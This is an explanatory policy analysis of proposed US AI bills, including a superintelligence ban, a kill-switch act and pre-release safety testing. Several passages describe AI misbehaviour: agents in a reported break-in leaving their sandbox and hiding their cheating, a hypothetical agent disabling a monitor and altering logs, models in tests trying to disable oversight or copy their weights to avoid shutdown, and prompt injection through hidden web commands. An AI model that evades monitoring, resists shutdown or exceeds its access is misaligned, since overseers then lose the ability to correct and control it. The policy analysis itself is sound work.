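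Deception is much broader. Pluribus, a poker program from 2019, bluffed well enough to beat professional players, and training it took less than $150 of computing. Nobody thinks it could lead to superintelligence, so that condition might exempt it. The sponsors were presumably thinking of something like the agents in July's Hugging Face break-in, which Axios reported tried to hide their cheating. A narrower rule could cover only systems that deceive the people responsible for supervising them.

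Self-modification also comes in degrees. Ganglani calls it a weak form of self-improvement when an engineer lets software choose the settings for its own training. A coding agent that rewrites its own instructions goes further. A model that designed and trained its successor with nobody checking the work would be close to recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. Casar emphasizes this danger most, but the bill uses the term only once and doesn't define it, according to Reason.

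On November 5 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research and development. If the old rate is 1 and the new rate is 2, AI accounts for more than half of the increase, so the rate without it would have been less than 1.5. By that estimate, AI has made progress at least a third faster. Prosecutors and defense lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research.

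Because the ban covers possession, people who had downloaded an open-weight model with one of these traits could be breaking the law by leaving it on a laptop. An exception for people who did not train the model, or a grace period for deleting it, would solve this.

### Prison terms and vague crimes

Under the bill, companies could be dissolved and people could be imprisoned for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. One federal law sets a maximum of 20 years for helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons program, but it applies only to people who act willfully or knowingly. The Sanders–Casar bill would also punish reckless violations, Reason points out. In criminal law, people are reckless if they know of a serious risk and go ahead anyway.

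Suppose a safety team tells its chief executive that a half-trained model may soon be able to deceive its testers. The executive lets training continue, and the model turns out to have the ability. That could be a reckless violation even if the executive wanted a harmless product. Supporters would say the law should deter this conduct. But the same rule gives companies a reason not to look for dangerous traits, because a team that never ran the test would face less liability. Protecting developers who promptly reported what they found and stopped work would help.

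Ganglani mainly objects that the definitions are too vague to justify sending anyone to prison. This objection has constitutional support, because a criminal law must tell ordinary people what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law because judges had to guess whether a type of crime carried "a serious potential risk" of injury. Deciding what "could lead to" superintelligence would require a harder guess, about a technology nobody has built. The list of six traits makes the bill more specific than that phrase alone, and the department could make it clearer still by publishing tests with pass marks. Until it did, a prosecution would be risky for the government and frightening for researchers.

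Regulators often ban bankers and brokers from the industry for misconduct. The only penalty for individuals in the September 3 summary is prison. An industry ban would be easier to impose than a long prison sentence and would keep a reckless manager away from the next training run.

### The argument for stopping

Supporters argue that the companies have already shown they cannot control what they build. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a September 3 press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, noted that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover its agents' breach in July. Sanders told reporters that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. He compared the possible damage to the Chernobyl nuclear disaster or a pandemic.

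That breach involved today's models. Superintelligence might be much harder to control, or it might come with better methods of control. But supporters don't need to show that disaster is certain. If a mistake could be irreversible and nobody can yet say how likely it is, it is reasonable to wait until someone can, provided that waiting is possible and doesn't create comparable dangers.

Two employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong," Cappelletti reported. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. He said he was not speaking for his employer.

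Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, share the worry but have backed a statement calling for a conditional ban, "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence can be built safely, as well as strong public support. Sanders quoted the statement in the draft of his March bill on data centers that his office published. The condition is not in the later bill.

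Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, objected mainly to the ban's permanence. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he accepted that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for years, and said that the country certainly needs an AI agency. He opposed a permanent ban that only the United States would observe. Congress could repeal a permanent ban, but repeal would normally need 60 votes in the Senate. A ban with a test for lifting it would give researchers a goal, and supporters would give up little if they are right that nobody can pass the test now.

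The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, did not endorse the bill either. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right." He did not describe that approach in that statement. Earlier in September, he had called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping.

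### Whether China would continue

The most common objection is that China would keep developing AI while American companies paused. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good*, made this argument against Sanders's earlier proposal for a moratorium. Trump also describes AI as a race with China.

The objection is serious for a pause of two to five years. If Chinese developers were a year behind when the pause began and kept working at full speed, they would catch up after a year and be ahead for the rest of the pause. The United States could delay them, though not stop them, by restricting exports of advanced chips, and the bill would make such controls part of national policy.

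How much a Chinese lead would matter depends on whether anyone can control superintelligence. If China could, it would gain enormous military and economic power, and a ban in the United States alone would be a bad mistake. The sponsors plainly believe that nobody could, in which case neither country would gain anything by winning the race. Even if they are right, an American pause would not remove the danger, because a system that escaped human control in China could harm people everywhere.

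Supporters therefore need an international agreement, and the bill would require the new department to work with the State Department toward one. Sanders told Cappelletti that Ronald Reagan had sat down with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev to work out a nuclear treaty, and that "we can do that again now." Casar makes the same Cold War comparison in Grabien's clip *Dem Rep. Casar*.

Reagan's example fits only part of the plan. The treaty he and Gorbachev signed in 1987 required both countries to destroy their medium-range missiles under inspection, and Reagan did not give up the American missiles first. President John F. Kennedy's approach in June 1963 is a closer match. He announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not either, and within two months the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning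 such tests.

The treaty banning biological weapons is a bad precedent. Richard Nixon renounced the weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972 but then secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in history. A laboratory is easy to hide, unlike a nuclear explosion in the air, which is easy to detect from far away. AI is somewhere in between. The largest data centers use so much power that satellites can spot them, but an inspector outside the building could not tell whether the computers were training a new model or answering customers' questions. An AI treaty would need inspections like those Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on the House committee on China, called for in September.

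In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office pointed out that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, and that Amodei, another industry leader, was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did.

Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a mandatory pause at home without an international deal. He replied that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments. That is a good answer to companies that want to regulate themselves, but it doesn't address what China would do. To address this, the sponsors could borrow from Kennedy and let the pause lapse after a year or two if China refused to negotiate.

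### The cost to medicine and science

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, objects that stopping AI development would delay medical and scientific benefits. Casar has said he is excited about the medical breakthroughs AI could bring, and the pause would not cover much of the AI used in medicine. AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins and helped win its developers a Nobel Prize in 2024, took roughly 3 × 10^21 operations to train, thousands of times less than the threshold.

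Scientists increasingly use the largest general-purpose models to read papers, write code and plan experiments, and the pause would stop companies from training better versions. If that delayed a treatment by three years, patients who needed it would be harmed. Supporters of the pause can reply that the treatment would still arrive, whereas an AI catastrophe might be irreversible.

The list of precursor characteristics could do more damage here than the pause, because it seems to apply to models of any size. In 2025 researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used a small genetic model, Evo, to design viruses that infect bacteria. Doctors may one day use such viruses to treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. A similar tool trained on human viruses could help someone make a weapon. Evo's developers had left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training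 data, and the department could keep such research legal on the condition that developers take similar precautions.

### Other pauses and a smaller bill

Ansari and El-Sayed have also called for a pause, but without the detail of the Sanders–Casar bill, which sets a threshold, an end point and penalties. Supporting a pause does not commit either of them to a permanent ban or prison terms, so their calls don't show that they would vote for the whole bill.

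In Britain, Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced a similar bill against superintelligence that the campaign group ControlAI had drafted, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Bills like his, from individual members without government backing, very rarely become law.

In late November Amodei proposed American legislation to slow the development of advanced AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that safety experts warned his plan would still allow dangerous progress, and Casar answered that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control."

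Casar may settle for less at first. In an interview released on November 11, he said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be an important priority in the new Congress and might win Republican support, Reason reported. Such a bill could avoid many of the problems above by leaving out the new department and the general definition of superintelligence. It would still have to distinguish a company whose engineers use AI to write code, as most now do, from one that lets AI design its successor. One workable rule would require named employees to approve each new training run and each major change to the training method, and to keep records that an inspector could check. Companies could comply without stopping work, and how much the rule slowed them would depend on how seriously those employees took the job.

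## Kill switches

The AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest companies building advanced AI to keep a way to shut their systems down, and it would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order them to use it. Companies could still build advanced AI. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill, H.R. 9917, on July 23, 2026, and it is still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in January. If it lapses, he will be well placed to revive it, because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on November 18, the party's fourth-ranking post in the House.

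*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters would require AI companies to keep a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll figure does not measure support for the government's power to order companies to use it, which is the more disputed half of the bill.

### Which companies would need a switch

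The draft Lieu posted of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices and the company offers it to others through an online service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

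At $2 an hour for an H100 chip, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or about 7 × 10^25 operations, which is about seven times the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. Llama 3.1 405B would need a charter under that bill but not a kill switch under this one. If cloud prices halved, a developer could use twice as much computation before this bill applied.

The revenue test could leave out the newest models. A model released in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so if the test counts each model's revenue separately, the bill would not apply to that model until January 2028. By then the company might have replaced it. DHS could prevent this by adding up the revenue from all of a company's covered models. But a laboratory that built a very capable system and sold little of it would still be exempt.

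DHS would have some freedom to fix such problems because the bill requires it to update the definitions within 90 days and every year after that. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which lost about a third of its staff in 2025, would do the work. The CyberScoop opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that CISA would have far too much discretion and that revenue and computing power are poor measures of danger. Both complaints are fair, but it would be hard to satisfy both because replacing the fixed numbers with a test of how dangerous a system is would give CISA more discretion.

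The bill also covers companies that build products on someone else's model. Monique Bhargava, a technology lawyer at Reed Smith, reads the bill as covering model developers and the first companies to build on their models, but not ordinary business customers. She pointed out in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that very few companies would meet the revenue test.

DHS would have 90 days to write a rule requiring covered companies to be able to stop a model from running, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the whole system down. DHS would also have to consider requiring milder tools, such as the ability to slow the model, give it fewer chips, disable one of its abilities or move customers to an earlier version. The 90-day deadline is very short, since major federal rules have usually taken years.

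The draft does not require companies to test their switches. DHS would check whether a shutdown had worked only after ordering one. CISA could probably require regular drills in its rule. It would have good reason to, because a company that has never shut down a busy model may not know which of its other services will fail with it.

### What counts as an emergency

DHS could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The draft lists four kinds:

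- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something that its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals an ability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario."

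*AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) described the last of these as a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend. The draft's general wording is broader because it sets no minimum level of risk, so it could cover a customer-service agent that started recommending a competitor's products.

The definition may also be too narrow, because it refers to unintended goals and an agent can do great harm while pursuing exactly the goal it was given. *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) says the model in the July break-in "was just trying to finish its homework," and a company's lawyers could make the same argument in court. The draft gives examples that help DHS, such as a system that changes its safety restrictions without permission, but the definition would be better if it named unauthorized methods as well as unintended goals.

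Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" do not count. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. Broadband Breakfast and CyberScoop both pointed out that this exemption seems to exclude the July incident that led to the bill. The draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so DHS could reply that the test ended when the agents left their sandbox. But the draft leaves "other structured testing" undefined, and one of the two OpenAI models was not yet on sale. Without some exemption, researchers who provoke bad behavior on purpose would have to report every success. The exemption could be limited to behavior whose effects stay inside the test environment.

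Lieu's office said the bill would also address an episode in June, when the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's account in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the department acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. A reported weakness doesn't count as an incident under the bill, so DHS could not have issued an order unless someone had already used the weakness to cause serious damage or a model had misbehaved in one of the other listed ways. Lieu says the power covers a model that "poses a catastrophic risk," but to match that description the bill would have to allow orders before any harm occurs. That would make it more useful in an emergency and easier to abuse.

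### One emergency from detection to restart

Suppose a company sells an agent that manages other businesses' computer systems. One customer tells it to cut costs. The agent finds that a monitoring program is using a lot of computing power, turns it off and alters the logs to hide the change. Concealing an action from a monitoring mechanism is a covered incident, even if nobody has lost money yet.

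| Day | What happens | What the bill provides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Company staff find the altered logs and suspend the agent at that customer | The company needs no order to act |
| 2 | The company reports the incident to DHS | Deadline of 15 days |
| 3 | The homeland security secretary orders the company to disable the agent for all customers but lets its chatbot keep running | The secretary must first consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence; the action must be proportionate |
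| 4 | The company saves the model's weights and activity records, notifies customers and confirms the shutdown; DHS then verifies it | The company must act "as soon as practicable" |
| 5 | The company petitions DHS to reconsider | Deadline of 48 hours after the order, which stays in force |
| 10 | DHS has not replied | Silence for five days counts as a refusal |
| 63 | Last day to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order | Deadline of 60 days after the order |
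| Later | The agent returns to service | No procedure |

The 15-day reporting period is long when an agent can spread a problem to thousands of customers in an afternoon. A brief notice within a day, with the full report to follow, would give DHS a chance to act in time.

A bigger gap is that the draft sets no end date for a shutdown order and no procedure for lifting one. If the company repairs the agent on day 20, the bill's 48-hour window for petitioning DHS has already closed. The company can then only ask informally or sue. A court would mainly consider whether the original order was lawful, which is of limited help to a company that accepts the order but has since fixed the fault.

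Congress has better precedents for deciding when a shutdown should end. A 2010 Senate cybersecurity bill, which critics called an internet kill switch, would have ended emergency measures after 30 days unless officials renewed them. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the plane in March 2019 and let it fly again 20 months later, once Boeing had changed the software and airlines had a list of required repairs and training. An AI company under a shutdown order would need a similar list of requirements, and probably a much faster decision.

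DHS could fine a company up to $20 million a day for refusing to obey an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations, but only after giving it notice and a chance for a hearing. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so the maximum fine would take about a third of its revenue. A very profitable company might pay for a while rather than obey. DHS could also refer the case to the attorney general, who could ask a judge to enforce the order.

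Under one surprisingly lenient clause, a violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. That makes sense for a faulty reporting form, but the clause would also cover a kill switch that fails in an emergency. The company could avoid any fine by repairing the switch within 30 days.

### What an order could reach

A shutdown is simplest when a model runs only in its developer's own data centers. A gateway checks customers' accounts and passes their requests to computers that hold the model's weights in memory. Staff can close the gateway, cancel customers' access or stop the program that runs the model. Even an agent operating on a customer's computer stops working if it needs the model's output for each step. A company that had prepared could do all this within minutes, and the weights would remain intact in storage.

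Stopping the model would not undo what it had already done. An agent might have created accounts on other computers, which would still exist, or started ordinary programs there, which would keep running. The customer's software might also switch automatically to another company's model, which could read the agent's notes and continue the task.

The worst case is a model that has copied its own weights to an outside computer. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which would take a little more than two hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Developers can make this much harder by limiting how much data leaves the computers that hold the weights. A stolen copy would also need a set of expensive chips to run on, which would make it easier to find.

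Many businesses use models through a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft, and the developer may not control the machines involved. In that case, an order to the developer would work only if its contract let it withdraw the model or if the provider cooperated. DHS could also send an order to the provider if the provider had earned enough from the model to be a covered company. If several clouds offered the model, officials would need a list of every place it was running.

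Some customers keep models on networks with no outside connection. In 2024 Microsoft set up OpenAI's GPT-4 on such a network for American intelligence agencies. OpenAI can't switch off a copy like that remotely, so the people who run the network have to do it.

For connected customers, a developer could design the software to stop unless it received a new permission every day. This would work even if a customer ignored a shutdown order. But a fault in the developer's permission system would also shut the software down for everybody, and someone would have to deliver each new permission to isolated networks by hand.

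A shutdown order would be least effective against open-weight models. The developer could close its own service and take down the download page, but copies that people had already saved would still run. The developer also could not build in a reliable remote switch, because the switch would be part of the software around the weights, which users can edit or replace. If DHS required control over every copy, developers would have to stop publishing weights to comply.

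The bill probably avoids that result. Publishing weights for download does not look much like offering an online service, and few developers earn $500 million from a model they give away. DHS would have to consider how developers release weights when it updated its definitions, so it could try to include open-weight models later. For now, Lieu is concerned with models whose weights are not released. In August he said Congress should act this year because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking companies (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

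Open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released, are sometimes useful in an emergency. Lau and colleagues reported that defenders used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to help contain the July break-in at Hugging Face. If DHS had just shut down the leading American models, both defenders and attackers would have needed alternatives.

### Cutting a system off from the internet

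Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities from AI systems and the destruction of any superintelligence, according to the sponsors' published summary. The summary does not mention disconnecting flagged systems from the internet, though that would be a natural step while officials decided whether either was necessary.

Disconnection could mean blocking only a model's outgoing connections. The model could still answer customers' questions but could not browse websites, send email or log in to other computers. This would work fairly well for a chatbot but less well for a coding agent, because customers run the code it writes on their own machines, which have their own connections.

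Full isolation would mean moving the model to computers with no network connection. Customers would lose access, as in a shutdown, but researchers could still study the model. Software barriers failed to contain OpenAI's agents in July, so physically removing the connection would be safer. Officials could isolate a model in a company's data center this way, but they would have to find each downloaded copy to isolate it too.

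Deleting a model's weights should be the last step. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve the weights after an order so that investigators could learn what went wrong. If Congress passed both bills, it would have to specify who decides when the investigation is over and the company can delete the weights.

### Earlier rules and existing powers

California came close to requiring a kill switch in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener, then a state senator and now a member-elect of Congress, would have applied to models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown," which included stopping the training. The developer's safety plan would also have had to describe when it would carry out a shutdown.

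After developers of open models objected, Wiener made clear that the duty did not extend to copies outside a developer's control. His bill would also have partly addressed the problem of other people's computers by requiring operators of large computing clusters to have a way to shut down the machines of any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model.

SB 1047 covered training, so it would have applied to unreleased models like the one in the July break-in, which the federal bill seems not to cover. But SB 1047 gave no agency the power to order an immediate shutdown, so the state attorney general would have had to go to court. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Wiener's next AI safety bill, SB 53, became law in 2025 without a shutdown requirement.

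Even so, federal export controls have already led a developer to take models offline. The June 2026 controls barred only foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, Roll Call reported. The department lifted the controls later that month, and Anthropic restored the models. The episode is good evidence that a developer can withdraw a model it hosts, and that officials can cause a shutdown without a law written for that purpose.

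In Europe, the AI Act has since August 2026 let the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

### Hospitals and businesses

A sudden shutdown could harm people who had nothing to do with the incident. A company may rely on one model for its billing, customer service or security. Ofonagoro warned in *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* that a shutdown order could interrupt a business unless it had a backup model ready. In a hospital, an interruption could delay care.

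A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024 gives some idea of the scale. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and hospitals postponed operations and airlines canceled thousands of flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under an hour and a half, but many organizations needed days to recover. An AI shutdown would be easier to reverse, because it would not damage customers' computers, but it might last much longer.

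Lieu replies that the response is "graduated by design," with a full shutdown only as a last resort, and compares it to recalls of unsafe food, toys and cars. The draft partly supports him, since orders must be proportionate and DHS must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rule on what companies have to build. But DHS does not have to consider that risk again when it issues an order, and customers might not hear about the order until it has taken effect. Requiring DHS to consult the regulators of hospitals and power companies before it issues an order, except when minutes mattered, would be a modest improvement.

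Recalls are also an imperfect comparison, because a family can usually eat something else if a company recalls its lettuce, but a hospital cannot safely move its records system to a model it has never tested. Large customers would have to arrange and test a backup in advance, which would be sensible even without the bill, since models also fail for ordinary reasons.

### Political misuse

For the next two years, the bill would give this power to a secretary chosen by President Trump. Charles (2026) warned in the headline of *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, a post on the conservative site Townhall, that the government could shut down AI technology "on a whim."

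That is an exaggeration, but the safeguards are weak. The secretary must consult two other officials but does not need their agreement, and the president can dismiss all three. No judge has to approve the order. The definition of losing control is so loose that a hostile administration could probably find a qualifying incident at any large AI company. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes it easy to imagine an administration using such a power against a developer that had refused its demands.

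The secretary must report each order to Congress, though the draft sets no deadline. The company can immediately challenge an order in the appeals court, and federal appeals courts can usually suspend an agency's order while they review it. Judges tend to defer to the government on national security, but they would expect evidence that an incident had occurred.

The June episode gives supporters a better argument. Lieu wrote that Washington "had to improvise with a blunt trade instrument," with no defined thresholds and no options short of a shutdown. The export-control law also exempts most decisions from the usual court review of agency actions. A company facing an order under the Kill Switch Act would therefore have more legal protection than Anthropic had in June. But the bill would leave the export-control power in place, so an administration could still use it to avoid the appeals court.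 To get the benefit Lieu describes, Congress would have to pass the bill and limit the use of export controls against AI models. It could also require a judge to confirm any shutdown within a few days.

### A target for attackers

CyberScoop compares the kill switch to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in government access. The writer argues that Congress would again be ordering companies to build in a weakness, one that attackers could use to knock AI systems offline.

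The comparison is weaker than it looks because DHS would send an order for the company's own staff to carry out, and would not hold a button or key itself. Developers can already turn off the models in their data centers, so requiring them to keep that ability adds little risk. The risk is greater if companies respond by putting remote switches inside customers' networks, where an intruder who found one could stop a bank's or a utility's software. CISA could ask for two employees to approve each shutdown, and could leave the shutdown of isolated systems to their operators.

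An attacker might be able to trigger a shutdown without breaking into the switch. People can trick AI agents into disobeying instructions by hiding commands in a web page or document. A foreign government could use such tricks to stage an incident, hoping that DHS would respond by shutting down a leading American model. Officials would have to find the cause before ordering anything drastic, and they might not know it in the first hours.

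CyberScoop also questions whether foreign governments would want American AI agents if the developers had to keep a remote kill switch. The June shutdown, which targeted foreigners, has already given those governments reason to worry. A law with clear limits might reassure them slightly, but customers who fear the American government would still have reason to run an open-weight model themselves.

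### False confidence

The most serious doubt is whether a kill switch would work against the kind of system people fear. In the Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), lawyers and technologists describe a hypothetical AI that attacks the power grid after changing the passwords on its own servers and locking its operators out. They argue that the switch would not fix this problem and would add new risks to infrastructure.

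A system that controlled its own servers could ignore a shutdown command sent through them, but a power cut to the building would be hard to evade unless it had copies elsewhere. Shutdown controls should therefore include physical ones, on separate systems that the model cannot reach. In controlled tests, some advanced models have tried to disable their oversight or copy themselves elsewhere to avoid being shut down.

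The Clipper Chip's history suggests how a kill switch could fail, though CyberScoop cites it for a different reason. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could forge the data the chip attached to each message for the government's use, so that the encryption still worked but officials could not read the message. The chip's built-in control could fail against anyone who wanted to evade it, and so could a kill switch if engineers tested it only on models that did not resist shutdown.

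DHS also can't order a shutdown unless someone notices that a system has misbehaved, and two of the four kinds of incident involve a system that hides what it is doing or resists control. The bill requires companies to report incidents they become aware of, but not to look for them. A company with poor monitoring would therefore have fewer incidents to report than a careful one, and DHS might take the lack of reports as a sign of safety.

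Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI, who supports the bill, called it "a great step in the right direction" but said that the risk of human extinction would need more work, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. A CyberScoop article argues instead for mandatory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear rules on liability. Those measures could prevent some emergencies, but a company would still need a way to stop a model when the measures failed.

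## Safety tests before release

Senator Mark Warner wants the government to examine the most powerful AI models before the public can use them. His latest bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, give it access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release, and let it set standards that developers would have to meet.

Government testing is voluntary for now. Under Trump's executive order of June 2026, companies may submit a model for cybersecurity tests up to 30 days before its planned release. In August, Warner and four other Democratic senators criticized the administration's case-by-case reviews and the opaque standards behind them, according to Sen. Warner's office (2026).

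### Warner's two bills

Accounts of Warner's plan differ because they accurately describe different bills. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) and a July summary from Sen. Warner's office (2026) described a testing framework with voluntary reports of safety incidents. Later accounts describe a board whose standards would be mandatory.

The July accounts cover the Secure AI Development Act, S. 5061. The mandatory standards come from a later bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. On September 29 Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Warner promised to keep pushing the later bill, so it is probably a better guide than S. 5061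 to what he will introduce in 2027.

The table compares both with S. 2938, the bill from Hawley and Blumenthal.

| | Warner, July | Warner, September | Hawley–Blumenthal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | National Security Agency (NSA) | AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department | Energy Department |
| Time before release | At least 21 days | At least 45 days | No fixed period |
| Standards | Voluntary guidance | Enforceable | Recommendations to Congress |
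| Incident reports | Voluntary | Mandatory | No separate duty |

The July bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), also has mandatory parts. A developer would have to give the NSA a frontier model's weights and the software needed to run them, and enter the model in a registry at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. But the NSA would respond only with guidance, which the developer could ignore.

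The fine for withholding access starts at $100,000 a day. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is less than 0.2% of daily revenue. The attorney general would first have to give the company seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over. A company that released a model too early could therefore sell it for at least a week and probably owe nothing.

### The board and its standards

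The September bill would have the board set technical standards and security controls, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Developers would also need safety plans. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, asked whether companies heading for enormous stock offerings would put safety ahead of their share price.

The July bill includes a similar body, the AI Risk Board. The heads of NIST, the NSA, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the cybersecurity agency CISA would each choose at least one member. The commerce secretary would add outside experts, some from AI companies and some with no ties to them. Members would serve terms of up to three years and need top-secret clearances.

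If Warner used the same arrangement for the new board, the commerce secretary could dominate it. "One or more" sets no upper limit, so the secretary could appoint several officials as well as all the outsiders, and the board decides by majority vote. This partly supports Cruz's objection that the September bill puts too much authority in the board and the Commerce Department. He said he would prefer a role for "independent judges." Fixing the number of seats for each agency would be simpler.

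Industry members are a harder problem on a board with enforceable standards, because a company employee could vote for a rule that the company already met and its competitors did not. The July board would write evaluations and best practices, so an employee could contribute useful knowledge without much power. Its conflict-of-interest policy would bar members from votes that directly and materially benefit their employers, but almost any standard for frontier models affects every developer. It would be safer to let company experts advise the board without voting.

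The July bill covers any model that performs, or that someone could modify to perform, at a high level on tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. This definition avoids the aging computation thresholds in other bills. But a developer needs to know whether the law applies before it plans a release, and it might have to run the tests for dangerous capabilities to find out.

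### Reporting incidents

Under the September bill, developers would have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if the incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

The 30-day limit is generous. It would have let OpenAI wait until about mid-August to report the July break-in at Hugging Face, unless officials considered the break-in an imminent national security threat.

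The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. The July bill counts any event that materially increases the risk of an AI system endangering life, health, property or the environment. That definition works for voluntary reports, but if reporting were mandatory, it could require a company to report every new trick for getting past its model's safeguards. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that officials still have no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Warner could avoid a similar delay by listing a few clear cases in the bill, such as a model entering an outside computer without permission.

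### What a failed test would lead to

Under the July bill, a developer would not have to wait for the NSA to finish its tests before releasing a model, and the bill has no process for resolving disagreements about the results. If the NSA received a model and found on day 15 that the model could break into a water utility's control systems, the agency would share guidance with the developer, but the developer could still release the model unchanged on day 21. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding, describes this arrangement as a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime.

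Under the September bill, whether the government could act on a failed test would depend on the standards. If a standard required models to refuse help with attacks on utilities, a model that failed that test would violate the standard, and the government could enforce it. If the standards covered only procedures, such as how a company protects its weights, a dangerous model could meet all of them. Roll Call's account of the bill doesn't mention a duty to wait for the board's approval, which the Sanders–Casar charter includes. A separate Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models outright, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

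Warner said his request was "as pared down as possible," and a bill without a veto should be easier to pass. Access has some value even without a veto, because a company that released a model after an official warning would find it hard to tell a court later that the harm was unforeseeable. But the warning would have little effect if it stayed classified. The bill could usefully add a short, renewable delay when testers found one of a few named dangers, with quick review by a judge. That might also come closer to what Cruz wants.

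### What the testers do

Many tests measure what a model can do if someone tries to misuse it. For hacking, testers set up a computer with a known weakness, hide a string of characters on it, and count how often the model retrieves the string. For biological weapons, they may ask the model expert-level questions about laboratory work, or give one group of volunteers the model and another group only a search engine, then compare the groups' results. Testers are trying to find the model's full ability, so they want a version without safeguards and enough computing power for many attempts.

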